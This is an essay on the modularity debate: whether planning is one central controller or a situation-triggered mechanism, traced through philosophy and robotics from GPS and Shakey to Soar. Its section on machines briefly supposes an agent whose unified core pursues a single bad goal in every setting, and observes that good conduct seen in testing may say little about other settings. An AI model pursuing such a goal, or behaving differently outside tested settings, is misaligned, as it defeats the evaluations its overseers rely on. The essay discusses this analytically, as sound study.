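# Is General-Purpose Reasoning One Central Controller or a Set of Situation-Triggered Mechanisms? The Modularity Debate and Unified AI Agents

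## What is in dispute, and the terms needed to follow it

Means-end reasoning is working out which action would bring about a wanted outcome. People do it when they plan a journey or mend a bicycle, and some machines do it too. Philosophers, psychologists and artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether this reasoning selects all of a creature's behaviour or is one mechanism among many, active only when a situation triggers it. The debate began with human and animal minds. It now matters for artificial systems too, because a machine controlled entirely by a single goal-seeking mechanism would behave quite differently from one with a planner that it sometimes uses.

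The philosopher David Papineau opens *The Evolution of Means-End Reasoning* (2001) with an everyday case. He wakes up needing a haircut, and this morning is his only chance for a fortnight. The barber down the road will want to discuss philosophy, so he chooses the one in Camden Town. The tube will be crowded, but the weather is good and the walk takes only twenty minutes. He concludes that he should put on shoes suited to the walk, eat breakfast now and go.

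Papineau takes it as uncontroversial that everyone can think like this, and that such thinking guides many human actions. Most of the dispute is about whether the process that got from the haircut to the shoes also keeps his legs moving on the way to Camden, or pulls him back from the kerb when a bus passes.

### The basic terms

Papineau's 2001 paper describes means-end reasoning as considering the consequences of various actions and choosing the one that best suits one's purposes. This definition needs to be stricter, because nearly every animal has some way of fitting its behaviour to its circumstances. Papineau points out in *Human Minds* that even sea cucumbers do. His *The Evolution of Knowledge* gives a stricter definition, a mechanism that combines separate pieces of general knowledge, of the form "if this, then that", and uses them to select behaviour. A creature with such a mechanism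 can conclude that an action will produce a result even if neither it nor any of its ancestors has ever seen that happen. The engineers who first sent a rocket to the moon had to reason this way, since nobody had learned the method by trial and reward.

A *planner* here is any mechanism, however simple, that does means-end reasoning by considering possible actions and their results. In *Practical reasoning in a modular mind*, the philosopher Peter Carruthers describes a very simple planner that some animals might have. It takes the strongest current desire, say for P, and searches for a belief of the form "if Q, then P". It checks whether the animal already has a movement routine for Q, and then whether the present surroundings allow it. If they do, the animal does Q; if not, the planner goes back a step and searches for beliefs of the form "if R, then Q". If it finds no usable action within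 a fixed number of steps, it turns to the next strongest desire. This planner can use beliefs about any subject, though it cannot even join two of them with an "and".

The if-then beliefs in that sketch serve as a *world model*, an internal representation of how the environment works that can be used to predict the results of actions. Researchers use the term loosely, and *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) finds them applying it to everything from learned simulators to video generators. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly as an approximation, with bounded error, of the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state. Under either definition, a world model is less than a planner because it does not choose actions.

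A *central controller* is a single mechanism that selects all of a system's behaviour. Early models of human cognition had one, in effect a homunculus, or little man, who regulated the systems below him. *Banishing the Control Homunculi in Studies of Action Control and Behavior Change* reports that many psychologists abandoned such models around the turn of the century because they could name what was controlled without explaining how the control worked. *Cognitive control & the anterior cingulate cortex* adds a difficulty about learning. A controller that picks between two lower mechanisms needs its own basis for choosing, which can come only from a built-in bias or from feedback on the results of earlier actions. Neither objection rules out a central controller, but a theory that posits one still has to explain most of how control works.

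A *situation-triggered mechanism* influences behaviour only when particular conditions activate it. What activates a mechanism is different from what it can process once active, but the literature on modules (specialised mental mechanisms, though authors differ on what else the word requires) has not always distinguished the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Modularity of Mind* (2009, revised 2025) describes both as ways of understanding how narrow a mechanism's domain is. An emergency telephone line is silent until somebody dials it, and then takes calls about fires, burglaries and heart attacks. A planner could likewise be inactive until particular conditions trigger it, and then reason about many kinds of problem.

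*Arbitration* is the process that settles which of several competing mechanisms determines the next action. One much-studied case is the competition between a planning system and a habit system in the brain. *The prefrontal cortex and (uniquely) human cooperation* describes an early proposal that control goes to whichever system's predictions of value are less uncertain. According to *Hierarchical Action Control*, it was still unknown in 2019 whether brains contain such an arbitrator. Arbitration does not require a central controller. When two people push on a door from opposite sides, the stronger prevails without anyone deciding between them. Papineau sees no reason why the brain should need a supervisor to settle which module runs, and adds only one module, to do the planning.

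### Four claims that are easy to run together

Someone who says that people, or machines, have "a general reasoner in charge" may be asserting any of the following:

1. A distinct mechanism for means-end reasoning exists (the *existence* claim).
2. That mechanism accepts any subject matter (the *generality* claim).
3. It selects all behaviour (the *control* claim).
4. It carries one set of goals across situations (the *unity* claim).

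Evidence for one of these often passes for evidence for the next, though each can be true while the next is false.

Rats are an example of an animal with means-end reasoning that is not general-purpose. They can use what they know of a space to find their way through a simple maze that is new to them, combining many facts about where each movement would take them. Papineau counts this as means-end reasoning by his own strict definition. But the facts are all spatial, and the ability does not imply that a rat could plan in the same way about food or rivals.

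The existence claim itself needs more support than competent behaviour, as a theorem by Richens and colleagues helps to show. They consider an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals, each a sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, with a success rate no worse than (1 − δ) times the best possible. They then set it either-or goals. Its choice of action indicates which of the two alternatives it has the better chance of achieving, and from enough such choices an observer can calculate the probabilities that govern the environment. For a transition whose true probability is *P*, the error in the estimate is at most

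$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a fifty-fifty transition and a perfect agent, sequences of 51 sub-goals reduce the error to 0.1, and sequences of 5,001 reduce it to 0.01. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partially observable environments, stochastic agents, and agents with a narrower range of goals. So a sufficiently capable agent's pattern of choices must contain a world model. But because the proof holds for any architecture, it cannot show whether a separate mechanism inside the agent consults the model and searches it.

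Papineau favours generality without control as an account of human beings. On his view, nearly all activity still runs as it did before planning evolved, on fast mechanisms that respond to need and opportunity. A separate planner, able to reason about anything, is used when the stakes are high and there is time to think. His example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two equal lines look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends. He expects that someone who has measured the lines will still point to the one that looks longer if asked without warning, but will rely on the measurement when betting a large sum. Papineau reports no experiment, but the example makes clear what the control claim would have to deny.

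Control without unity is easier to specify for a machine than to picture in an animal. Richens and colleagues define an agent as a rule that takes in the history so far and a goal, and returns an action. Every action comes from that one rule, so the control claim is true of the agent. But the goal is given from outside, and successive goals may be unrelated. Carruthers's small planner would be in much the same position if it were an animal's only route to action, since it serves whichever desire is strongest at the time.

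The unity claim is worth arguing about only if it rules something out. If we can credit an animal with the single standing goal of "food when hungry and safety when threatened", every change of aim becomes part of one plan, and the claim is true of anything. On a reasonable reading, the claim rules out trade-offs between goals that shift merely because a different mechanism has activated the planner. An animal that would accept a certain danger for an apple while foraging should accept the same danger for the same apple, when equally hungry, while dealing with a rival. A system has a *unified goal-seeking core* if it meets this condition and its planner governs its behaviour in every situation.

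### The primate, the apples and the predator

Papineau's test case in *Human Minds* separates the possible designs quite well. In it, a primate shakes apple trees when it is hungry, and throws any apples within reach at predators when it is threatened. One day a predator appears and there are no apples on the ground. Will the primate shake the tree?

Suppose first that a central controller selects everything the primate does, and that it plans as Carruthers describes. The primate's strongest desire is for the predator to be gone. Throwing an apple would achieve that, but the primate has none. It could get one by shaking the tree, which is within reach. So it shakes the tree, unless the controller finds a better option, such as running away.

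Without the planner, the primate has only situation-triggered mechanisms. Hunger triggers shaking, and threat triggers throwing. The knowledge that shaking yields apples exists only as a link between hunger and an arm movement, and the knowledge that apples repel predators exists only as another such link. The primate can't combine the two. Because a predator doesn't trigger shaking, the primate stands there with nothing to throw or does whatever else threat triggers.

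The third design is a *shared planner*, a general planner that takes its goals from whichever other mechanism calls on it. Here the mechanism that responds to threats passes along the goal of getting rid of the predator, the planner chains the two facts together, and the primate shakes the tree. All of this depends on the call being made. If planning comes into play only when there is time for it, as Papineau supposes for humans, the primate should shake the tree when the predator is across the valley and not when it is ten paces off. (A central controller that allowed for the time planning takes could show the same pattern.)

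If the primate does shake the tree, that is weaker evidence of general planning than it seems. Natural selection could have produced a direct link from predators to shaking, or the animal could have discovered the trick by accident once before. Papineau also notes that hunger may have taught the primate to want apples for their own sake. If predators come to trigger that same desire, and the desire triggers shaking, the animal will do something wholly new without any general planner. An innate desire for apples under threat would have the same effect.

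One way to tell these apart is to let the primate learn, away from any tree, that apples no longer frighten this predator. A planner that used the new fact would immediately stop shaking trees for ammunition, whereas an acquired desire for apples should persist until it faded through repeated disappointment.

If the primate also passed that test, the existence claim would be well supported. The generality claim would not, because a planner restricted to fruit and missiles could pass too, and showing more would require a chain of reasoning through unrelated subjects. The control claim would also remain unsupported, because the primate's ordinary shaking when hungry might still run on the old trigger. To find out, one could let the primate see wasps nesting in the tree, after it has learned elsewhere that wasps sting, and watch whether it stops shaking for food before it has been stung there.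 It should stop if a central controller uses what it knows, but it would keep shaking if it has a shared planner that hunger does not activate. A single episode with a single goal provides no evidence about the unity claim.

Failure would be nearly as ambiguous, because a primate that ignores the tree may be unable to connect the two facts, or it may have connected them and preferred to run.

### Why the unity claim matters for machines

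Much worry about capable artificial agents concerns what they would pursue if left to themselves, and this worry depends mostly on the unity claim. Skill at planning does not establish that claim. Richens and colleagues describe a maintenance robot that must either repair a faulty machine or find an engineer. To do well, it has to plan by comparing its chances of completing the repair with its chances of finding someone. It could plan just as well for a different task the next day. Their definition of a capable agent requires success at many goals and deliberately leaves out the assumptions of rational choice theory, which current agents do not satisfy. Zhu similarly describes the aim of building generalist agents as finding one policy that earns high reward across many tasks, with the task as an input.

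Real systems may still have a unified core, since training might produce one even where nobody specified it. But the claim that a system has goals of its own that it pursues everywhere needs evidence beyond the fact that it plans well across many subjects.

This difference matters in practice to anyone testing such a system. If the system has a unified core, its conduct in one setting is evidence about its conduct in all the others, and it would use its full planning ability to pursue a single bad goal in every setting. If different mechanisms supply goals to a shared planner, good conduct in one setting may be only weak evidence about conduct in another where a different mechanism supplies the goal. Established methods can infer an agent's goal from its behaviour and a world model, but for a system of this second kind they could correctly infer a different goal in each setting.

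## Central planners in early artificial intelligence and the robots built without them, 1957–2000

The first general programs for means-end reasoning were also central controllers, though mainly because they had no bodies and no other tasks. Allen Newell, Cliff Shaw and Herbert Simon developed the General Problem Solver in 1957 to solve puzzles and to study how people solve them. Nearly all it did was choose the next step in a puzzle. Engineers later gave similar planners to robots, which had to act in rooms where things moved and sensors failed.

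### The General Problem Solver

The program used a method called *means-ends analysis*:

1. Compare the present state with the goal and find the differences.
2. Take the largest difference, according to a ranking supplied in advance.
3. Look up an operator (an action the program has a description of) that reduces differences of that kind.
4. If the operator's preconditions hold, apply it and start again from the new state.
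5. If they do not hold, make them a subgoal and run the same procedure on that.

In the haircut example, Papineau is at home with long hair and wants short hair. A barber can remove that difference, but only for someone in the shop, so being in the shop becomes a subgoal. The difference is now one of location, which walking can reduce. Walking requires shoes and he is barefoot, so wearing shoes becomes the next subgoal. Nothing stops him from putting on shoes, so the plan is complete. He will put on shoes, walk to the shop and get his hair cut. The procedure found these steps in the reverse order, starting with the haircut.

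*A Guide to the General Problem-Solver Program GPS-2-2* (Newell, 1963) takes the General Problem Solver through a logic exercise, turning "R and (if not P, then Q)" into "(Q or P) and R". This takes three rewritings: swapping the two sides of the "and", replacing "if not P, then Q" with "P or Q", and swapping P and Q. The program chooses its rewritings from a table that lists which rules can change each kind of difference between two expressions.

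The core of the program took up 4,700 words of computer memory and contained nothing about logic or any other subject. A separate package for each subject supplied the objects, operators and ranking of differences. Newell lists a package of 2,100 words for logic and one of 900 for the missionaries and cannibals puzzle, in which both groups must cross a river in a small boat. This design partly supports the claim that the program was general. But somebody had to write each subject down in the required form, and the program worked with one package at a time, so it could not combine a fact about boats with a fact about logic.

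In a section of the guide headed "Centralization of Decision-Making", Newell explicitly assigns all important decisions to a top-level executive routine. If a lower routine reached such a decision halfway through its work, it had to stop, report upwards and wait to resume. The programmers had to split routines into fragments to make this possible, and Newell concedes that the result is confusing to read. The executive was also rather crude, mostly working through a list of things to try in an order the programmers had built in.

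The General Problem Solver does not support the unity claim, because users gave it its goals one problem at a time.

### STRIPS and Shakey

At the Stanford Research Institute, means-ends analysis became the source of a robot's actions. Fikes and Nilsson (1971), in *STRIPS*, describe a planner whose world model is a set of logical sentences, such as one stating that box 2 is at place *c*. Each operator has a precondition, a list of sentences to delete from the model and a list to add. The operator for pushing an object *k* from *m* to *n* looks like this:

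- **Precondition:** the robot is at *m*, and *k* is at *m*.
- **Delete:** the robot is at *m*; *k* is at *m*.
- **Add:** the robot is at *n*; *k* is at *n*.

STRIPS first tries to prove from the model that the goal is already true. If the proof fails, STRIPS uses the unfinished proof as the "difference" and looks for an operator whose additions would let the proof continue. Suppose the robot is at *a*, boxes 1, 2 and 3 are at *b*, *c* and *d*, and the goal is to get all the boxes to one place. Pushing box 2 to *b* would take the proof further. The robot must be beside box 2 to push it, so getting to *c* becomes a subgoal. The finished plan is to go to *c*, push box 2 to *b*, go to *d* and push box 3 to *b*.

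The planner satisfies the existence claim even on Papineau's strict definition, because it combined separate general facts about going and pushing into a sequence that nobody had written. Some of Fikes and Nilsson's colleagues asked why a planner was needed when a programmer could write such sequences by hand. Fikes and Nilsson replied that any set of ready-made routines is finite, and that tasks just outside it require a process for chaining the routines together. Their reply is still a good answer to anyone who thinks a creature or a robot could do without a planner.

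The robot, Shakey, was a radio-controlled cart that carried a television camera and shook when it moved. The institute worked on it from 1966 to 1972. Fikes, Hart and Nilsson (1972) remark that tasks like Shakey's seem to demand little intelligence but pose important conceptual problems. *Shakey the Robot* (Nilsson, 1984) describes a control system with five levels. The lowest was the hardware. Above it were simple actions, such as tilting the camera or rolling, and then packaged skills, such as pushing an object. STRIPS assembled the skills into plans, and an executive program called PLANEX carried them out.

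Even Shakey was not entirely under central control. It had whisker-like touch sensors, and by default it stopped when one of them touched an obstacle. Higher-level programs could switch that reflex off, but if the robot ran into something immovable, it backed away six inches, and no program could override that.

Planning was slow. STRIPS needed 66 seconds to work out how to push three boxes together and 123 seconds to plan a trip to another room, and it spent most of that time proving things. Fikes and Nilsson attached little importance to the exact times, since much of the code ran inefficiently. They worried more about how fast the search grows as a problem gets further from what the system can already do. None of their three test plans had more than six steps, and one was silly. To reach a high light switch, the plan had the robot climb onto a box, climb off again, push the box to the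 switch and climb back on. (The real Shakey could not climb at all.)

In Shakey's planned experiments, the robot's model of its surroundings began with 170 logical statements about seven named areas, doorways and boxes. The researchers made such a model possible by simplifying the surroundings, with plain painted blocks, even lighting and a dark strip along the foot of the walls. *STRIPS, a retrospective* (Fikes and Nilsson, 1993) lists the planner's assumptions: only one action happens at a time, actions take no time, and nothing changes except through the planned actions. When Shakey carried out a plan, the result often differed from the planner's prediction.

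After each step, Shakey's PLANEX program worked back from the goal to check which parts of the remaining plan still had their conditions met. It could skip a step that was no longer needed, repeat one that had failed, or return the problem to STRIPS if no part of the plan still applied. Shakey could therefore adjust its plans as it carried them out, but PLANEX relied on sensor reports without checking them, and replanning required another long search.

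Most later robots of this type had the same division into sensing, planning and acting. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, describes two ways they failed. The surroundings could change while the planner was still working, so the finished plan was useless. Or one step could go wrong, and the robot would carry out all the later steps in the wrong place. Gat calls the second problem "running researcher syndrome", after the people who had to chase the robot and hit its emergency stop button. Both failures count against giving a slow planner control of everything a robot does, but not against the existence and generality claims, since a well-reasoned plan can still be finished too late.

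### Robots with nothing in charge

In *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot*, Rodney Brooks (1986) of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed building a complete robot that did one simple thing, testing it thoroughly, and then adding further layers without altering the first. He called this design the *subsumption architecture*. Level 0 avoids contact with objects, level 1 wanders about, and level 2 picks distant places and heads for them. In the usual design, by contrast, information passed from sensors to model to planner to motors, and the robot could not move until every part worked.

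Each layer consists of small modules, which are simple processors that move between a handful of states according to fixed rules. Modules send one another messages along wires. Each input holds only the latest message, so a message is lost if another arrives before the module reads it. The modules share no memory, and no module controls all the others.

A higher layer can interfere with a lower one for a set time in two ways. *Suppression* replaces a module's usual input message with a different one, and *inhibition* blocks a module's output messages.

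In the lowest layer, level 0, one module treats every object detected by sonar as a force pushing the robot away, with a strength that falls off as the square of the distance, and adds the forces together. A second module, Runaway, turns a large total into a command to move off. At level 1, a module called Wander produces a new heading about every ten seconds, and another, Avoid, bends that heading away from obstacles using the same total force. Avoid's command then suppresses Runaway's on its way to the motors. If Avoid stops sending commands, Runaway's get through again. The designer fixed these priorities in the wiring, so no central module has to choose between the commands.

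The robot also had no central model of the world. One module kept a rough map of nearby obstacles, and another added up how far the robot had travelled, but each passed its results only to the modules wired to it.

Brooks's argument rested largely on the robot working. It spent a few hours moving around a laboratory and a machine room without hitting anything, though Brooks admits that the moving obstacles "have been careful to move slowly". With only level 0 running, it sat in open space until someone came near, and two people could herd it through doorways. With level 2 added, it could head for the far end of a room and get there even after people walking across its path had forced it to detour. Sometimes a sonar error put its target behind a wall. No part of the robot diagnosed the error. The robot stopped where the pull of the target balanced the push of the wall, until a module that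 responded to idleness triggered a search for a new target.

Brooks concluded that a mobile robot needs no central control module and can be "a system of agents each busy with their own solipsist world". The evidence is convincing for behaviour of this kind. All four claims were false of the robot, or very nearly so, yet an observer would have said that it was trying to cross the room. (Level 2 did include a module named Pathplan, but it only steered towards a given angle and distance.) In 1986, however, Brooks still intended to include planning. His list of levels went up to 7, with planning routes from a map at level 3 and making plans to change the world at level 6. Gat notes that Brooks rejected plans and symbolic models more firmly in later work.

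Those upper levels proved hard to reach. The most ambitious subsumption robot, Herbert, was supposed to find drinks cans in an office and bring them back. According to Gat, there is no record of it completing the task without a mistake, and by 1998 no other subsumption robot had matched it. Gat quotes two engineers, Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone, who had tried the architecture and found that the layers were not independent enough. Because upper layers interfered with the internal workings of lower ones, a small change at the bottom could mean redesigning everything above. Hartley and Pipitone also found that very similar situations could call for different actions depending on the context, which is a problem for a robot that responds mostly to what is in front of it.

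Relying on the present scene also limits a robot's foresight. A sonar pulse can glance off a smooth wall and fail to return, so the wall seems to disappear. Gat points out that a robot with no record of having just detected the wall may drive into it. A robot also needs stored information about what its actions lead to in order to plan ahead.

The layered robots also had trouble taking on new goals. Gat describes two robots with a related layered design, Tooth and Rocky III, in which the higher layers advised the lower ones rather than overriding them. Tooth collected foam cups and carried them to a light bulb, and Rocky III did something similar outdoors. Both ran dozens of trials without failing, but their designers had to rewrite the control program to give them a different task. Brooks's wiring was only slightly more flexible, since the only goals it could accept were a direction and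 a distance.

Marvin Minsky, a colleague of Brooks, applied a similar idea to the human mind in *The Society of Mind* (1986). In his account, intelligence comes from the way "agents", processes too simple to have minds of their own, are connected. When a child plays with blocks, an agent called Builder only switches on other agents that find, lift and place a block. Builder competes with the agents for eating and sleeping, and conflict among an agent's subordinates weakens it against its competitors. The book also includes means-end reasoning, in the form of "difference-engines" that act to reduce the difference between a present and a desired situation. Minsky traces these to the General Problem Solver, but gives them no authority over the rest of the society. His theory therefore favours the existence claim and opposes control and unity, but he offered it as a theory to develop and ran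 no experiments to test it.

### Planners that wait to be called

Around 1990, at least three groups of robot builders arrived more or less independently at the same compromise. Their *three-layer architectures* keep a planner but stop the rest of the robot from having to wait for it. In Gat's version, a *controller* runs fast routines that connect sensors to motors, such as following a wall. A *sequencer* selects which routine should run next, using a memory of what has happened so far. A *deliberator* does the slow work, including any search through possible futures. The robot may switch routines several times between the moment the deliberator receives a problem and the moment it returns an answer. (Engineers have since wrapped planning programs around language models.)

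The groups disagreed about whether the planner or the sequencer should be in control. In the 3T architecture, the planner produces a plan and the sequencer carries it out. In Gat's ATLANTIS, the sequencer is in charge and sends the planner specific queries when needed. This difference matters for the control claim. A 3T robot still takes its overall direction from a planner, although fast routines handle the details. The planner in ATLANTIS is a situation-triggered mechanism, much closer to the shared planner in the example of the primate and the apples.

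Gat's robot Alfred, a cylinder a foot across, entered two events at a 1993 contest. In the first, it had to escape from a furnished office. It wandered for a minute to estimate its position, then tried each of the three possible doors in turn, which required no planning, and it came second. In the other event, it had to find a coffeepot in a maze and deliver it. Alfred had a map of the maze but was not given its starting position. It followed a wall and recorded its turns until the deliberator could match the sequence to one place on the map, and the deliberator then planned its routes. Alfred was the only robot to finish, though people had to tell it when the coffeepot was near because it had no sensor for coffeepots. In both events, a safety routine slowed or stopped the robot near obstacles without input from the deliberator.

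The deliberator searched every possibility in a small maze. Gat calls it "trivial and uninteresting", and the example was meant to show that a very simple planner is enough when the routines beneath it are good. Gat's case against central planning is practical and depends on speed. A planner that was fast enough compared with its surroundings could sit in the controller and run everything, as in the old sense-plan-act design, but in Gat's experience no planner was fast enough in realistic surroundings. The robots of the 1990s are therefore evidence against central planning partly because their computers were slow, and a creature or machine with more computing power might not face the same trade-off.

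Soar, which John Laird, Newell and Paul Rosenbloom described at length in 1987, triggers deliberation differently. It is a general problem-solving architecture built from if-then rules. On each cycle, every rule that matches the current situation fires. Some rules propose operators, and others create preferences among them. A fixed decision procedure then selects an operator if the preferences single one out.

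If they do not, Soar has reached an *impasse*. For instance, two operators may be tied, there may be no proposed operator, or the chosen operator may be impossible to apply in the current situation. Soar then makes resolving the impasse a subgoal and searches for a way to do so, often by simulating what each option would lead to. Once the search produces a result, Soar traces which features of the original situation the result depended on and stores a new rule that goes straight from those features to the result. This process is called *chunking*. The next time those features occur, the rule fires and there is no impasse.

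Suppose a Soar program is planning Papineau's trip to Camden Town, and its rules favour neither the tube nor walking. It simulates both and finds that walking is more pleasant, because the tube is crowded and the weather is good, so it stores a rule to prefer walking under those conditions. The new rule is a *heuristic*, a rule that recommends an action based on features of the situation without searching through consequences. On a later morning with the same conditions, an observer would see the program make the same choice, but this time without planning. If workmen had dug up the pavement, a new search could take that into account, but the stored rule would still favour walking unless another rule opposed it.

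Of the four claims, Soar supports generality, since an impasse can arise in any subject for which it has rules. It also supports the control claim, because one decision procedure selects every operator, though that procedure only compares preferences and does not plan. The existence claim is harder to judge, because Soar has no separate planning mechanism and its searches use the same rules and decision procedure as everything else. As for unity, the programmer supplies the first goal.

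### Bryson's comparison

Joanna Bryson's survey *Cross-Paradigm Analysis of Autonomous Agent Architecture* (2000) compared robots in Brooks's tradition, layered designs and architectures such as Soar. She treated the history of each tradition as evidence, reasoning that a feature engineers keep adding, whatever they started with, is probably useful. She found three such features in successful architectures: abilities divided into modules, some hierarchy or fixed sequence for choosing between actions, and a separate process that monitored the surroundings and could interrupt.

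Bryson (2010), in *Structuring Intelligence*, defends the second of these against researchers who thought that any hierarchy must make behaviour slow and brittle. She points out that subsumption, which some writers had taken as proof that intelligence needs no such structure, is itself a stack of modules ordered by priority. In her own experiment with a simulated agent that had several goals and faced several threats, a hierarchical system that attended to only some of its options at a time did better than a "fully aware" system that attended to all of them at once.

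The hierarchical system ignored some useful information, but it was easier to design and adjust, and Bryson thinks the adjustments more than made up for the loss. The experiment therefore compares what a designer managed to build with each method, and a better designer might have reversed the result. Bryson also argues that evolution and individual development face the same problem of too many combinations, and should favour hierarchy for the same reason. This is plausible, but a system that is easy for a programmer to adjust may not be easy for natural selection to adjust.

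Bryson's findings support a limited form of central organisation, in which one structure ranks and orders the modules and something separate can interrupt it. They don't show that a planner should be at the top of that structure. In her own systems, a person wrote the hierarchy in advance, so the agent could choose sensibly among its goals without working out new ways to reach them.

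## From Fodor's central system to a mind made wholly of modules, 1983–2006

While engineers argued about whether a planner should run a robot, philosophers and psychologists were having a similar argument about people. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that specialised modules handle perception and language, while a general central system, which can draw on everything a person knows, forms beliefs and makes plans. Evolutionary psychologists soon replied that no such central system exists, and that many more modules do the reasoning Fodor assigned to it.

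### Fodor's modules

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy lists nine features that Fodor thought typical of a module. A module deals with a narrow subject matter, works fast, and starts whether or not the person wants it to. Its intermediate steps are inaccessible to consciousness and its outputs are simple. It has its own brain circuitry, breaks down in characteristic ways, and develops on a regular timetable. The ninth feature is *encapsulation*, which Fodor came to treat as essential. While the module is working, it can use only its input and its own store of information, not information held elsewhere in the mind. Fodor counted a mechanism as a module if it had most of the nine features to a fair degree.

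The Müller-Lyer illusion is the classic illustration of encapsulation. The two lines still look unequal after they are measured, because the visual system has no access to the result. Encapsulation also helps explain why modules are fast, since a mechanism with little information to search can finish sooner. People who repeat speech aloud as they hear it lag by only about a quarter of a second, roughly one syllable.

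Perception may be less isolated from other information than Fodor thought. People who see one flash with two beeps report seeing two flashes. When a cough replaces the sound before "eel", listeners hear "wheel" if the sentence later mentions an axle and "peel" if it mentions an orange. But the argument about planning concerns Fodor's central system, not perception.

### Why Fodor kept belief and planning apart

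Fodor gave two reasons why an encapsulated mechanism could not settle what a person believes. One is that anything a person knows may be relevant to any question, a property he called *isotropy*. Botany, for example, could constrain astronomy if somebody thought of the connection. Papineau's choice of barber could likewise depend on a news report about a march through Camden, a friend's remark about a retirement or the memory of a blister, so nobody could list the relevant facts in advance.

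The other reason is that support for a belief depends on the belief system as a whole. Fodor called this property *Quinean*, after the philosopher W. V. Quine. Suppose Papineau finds the barber's shop closed on a weekday. The barber may be ill, on holiday or out of business. Papineau's other beliefs together determine which explanation is simplest and which would disturb them least.

Fodor thought this made central thought very hard to explain as computation. Sperber's *In Defense of Massive Modularity* sets out the version of the argument in Fodor's later book, *The Mind Doesn't Work That Way* (2000). A computation applies rules to the form of particular representations. Given "if the street is wet, it has been raining" and "the street is wet", a machine can derive "it has been raining" by inspecting only those two sentences. But it can't tell whether believing a sentence would simplify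 a whole system of beliefs by inspecting that sentence alone, because the same belief may simplify one person's system and complicate another's.

A program could try to examine the whole system every time, but this would take an enormous amount of computation. Any set of beliefs might matter jointly, and *n* beliefs form 2ⁿ sets. Twenty beliefs form more than a million sets, and three hundred form more sets than there are atoms in the observable universe. Fodor saw no way round this. He proposed a "First Law of the Non-Existence of Cognitive Science", according to which the more global a mental process is, the less anybody understands it.

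Fodor's evidence that ordinary thought is global came mostly from an analogy with science. Carruthers, in *The Mind is a System of Modules Shaped by Natural Selection*, objects that science is a public, social activity and a poor model for individual thought. The objection is fair, but it doesn't defeat Fodor's argument against encapsulation, which requires only that everyday thinking can draw on a wide and unpredictable range of beliefs, as it does when someone chooses a barber.

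Fodor's central system satisfies the existence and generality claims. It also comes fairly close to satisfying the control claim, because it receives the modules' outputs and passes its conclusions to the systems that produce behaviour. Nothing in his argument supports the unity claim, since a system that can draw on every belief may still pursue incompatible goals at different times.

### Three arguments for modules everywhere

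The rival view, *massive modularity*, is that reasoning and planning are modular too. Its defenders use "module" more loosely than Fodor did. Carruthers starts from an everyday sense of the word, a part that can be isolated and has its own function, such as a hi-fi's tape deck, which works without the CD player. He expects modules to work without *most* of the information elsewhere in the mind, whereas Fodor required them to work without any of it.

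The evolutionary psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby argued that our ancestors faced many distinct problems, such as finding food, choosing mates and avoiding predators, and that a specialised mechanism for each would outperform a general one. They also argued that a purely general learner could not have survived, because it would have no single measure of error to learn from. A mistake in choosing a mate has nothing in common with a mistake in dealing with a lion. For example, a general learner that worked out that sex produces children, and so pursued sex at every opportunity, would soon commit incest.

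Some useful facts are also invisible within one lifetime. According to the biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule, natural selection favours helping a relative when

$$C < rB$$

where *C* is the cost to the helper, *B* is the benefit to the relative, and *r* is the probability that the two share a given gene through common descent. For full siblings *r* is 1/2, so the benefit must be more than twice the cost. For first cousins *r* is 1/8, so it must be more than eight times the cost. Nothing an animal sees when it helps a cousin would teach it the number eight.

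Samuels (1998), in *Evolutionary Psychology and the Massive Modularity Hypothesis*, accepts nearly all of this but denies that it implies modules. In his Library Model, the mind contains specialised bodies of knowledge, many of them innate, but a single general reasoner uses them all. Such a reasoner could have innate knowledge of whom to avoid as a mate and how much to help a cousin, and could use specialised knowledge to narrow the options it considers. Cosmides and Tooby's arguments count against a reasoner that starts with no knowledge, but a general reasoner need not start that way. Samuels's reply seems decisive against this argument, though it leaves open which design people have.

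The assumption that specialised mechanisms outperform general-purpose ones is doubtful. Woodward and Cowie point out in *The Mind is not (just) a System of Modules* that the better design depends on how quickly the environment changes and how serious each kind of mistake is. They cite evidence that both the climate and the social world of early humans were unstable, which would have favoured quick learning and flexible behaviour.

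**Evolvability.** Carruthers argues that evolution typically adds special-purpose parts to what already exists. We don't expect one organ to do the work of both heart and liver, and he sees no reason to expect one mental system to do such different jobs either. His argument rests on the idea that natural selection can improve a complex system only if it can change one part without disrupting the others.

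Woodward and Cowie reply that selection often can't do this. It can change skin colour with little effect on the rest of the body, but it cannot easily change the number of lungs, because that depends on the genes that make the body symmetrical. Brain regions may be more like lungs, since their sizes vary together across species in a predictable pattern. Size is a crude measure, though, and selection might still rewire a region without enlarging it. Selection also reuses old parts, such as feathers, which first kept animals warm and only later served for flight.

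Carruthers accepts the point about reuse and allows modules to share components. This concession weakens his argument, because a change to a shared component may affect every module that uses it, and modular design was supposed to prevent such effects.

Carruthers considers his most important argument to be the one from tractability, which reverses Fodor's own. Carruthers argues that the mind works by computation, and that no computation that had to consult all of a person's beliefs could finish in a useful time. Fodor despaired of explaining central thought, but Carruthers concludes that the mind must consist wholly or largely of systems that each ignore most of what the person knows.

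The encyclopedia reports Samuels's 2005 objection that a system can have access to information without using all of it. A reader in a library with open shelves can take down any book, but takes down only a few. Similarly, a tractable system has to be selective about which information it uses, but it can still have access to all of it. Encapsulation does not guarantee tractability either, since a chess program with access only to the position on the board still cannot search every possible continuation.

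Samuels's objection does not explain how a general-purpose reasoner knows which stored knowledge to consult. Woodward and Cowie admit that they cannot explain how people do this. They add that modular theories are worse placed to explain it, because even a decision about whether to cooperate with someone can depend on many different beliefs.

Carruthers also cited artificial intelligence as evidence. He thought nearly everyone in the field assumed modular designs, and he described large neural networks as successful mainly at recognising patterns. That evidence is out of date. Language models now write software and prove theorems, and their designers did not give them a separate module for each subject. Training may still produce specialised parts inside them, but nobody had to build those parts in advance to make the computation feasible.

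### The cheater experiments

The best-known experimental evidence for a module in central thought comes from a puzzle called the *Wason selection task*. The experimenter states a rule of the form "if P, then Q" and shows four cards, each with information on both sides. The visible sides read P, not-P, Q and not-Q. The participant must pick the cards that could reveal a violation.

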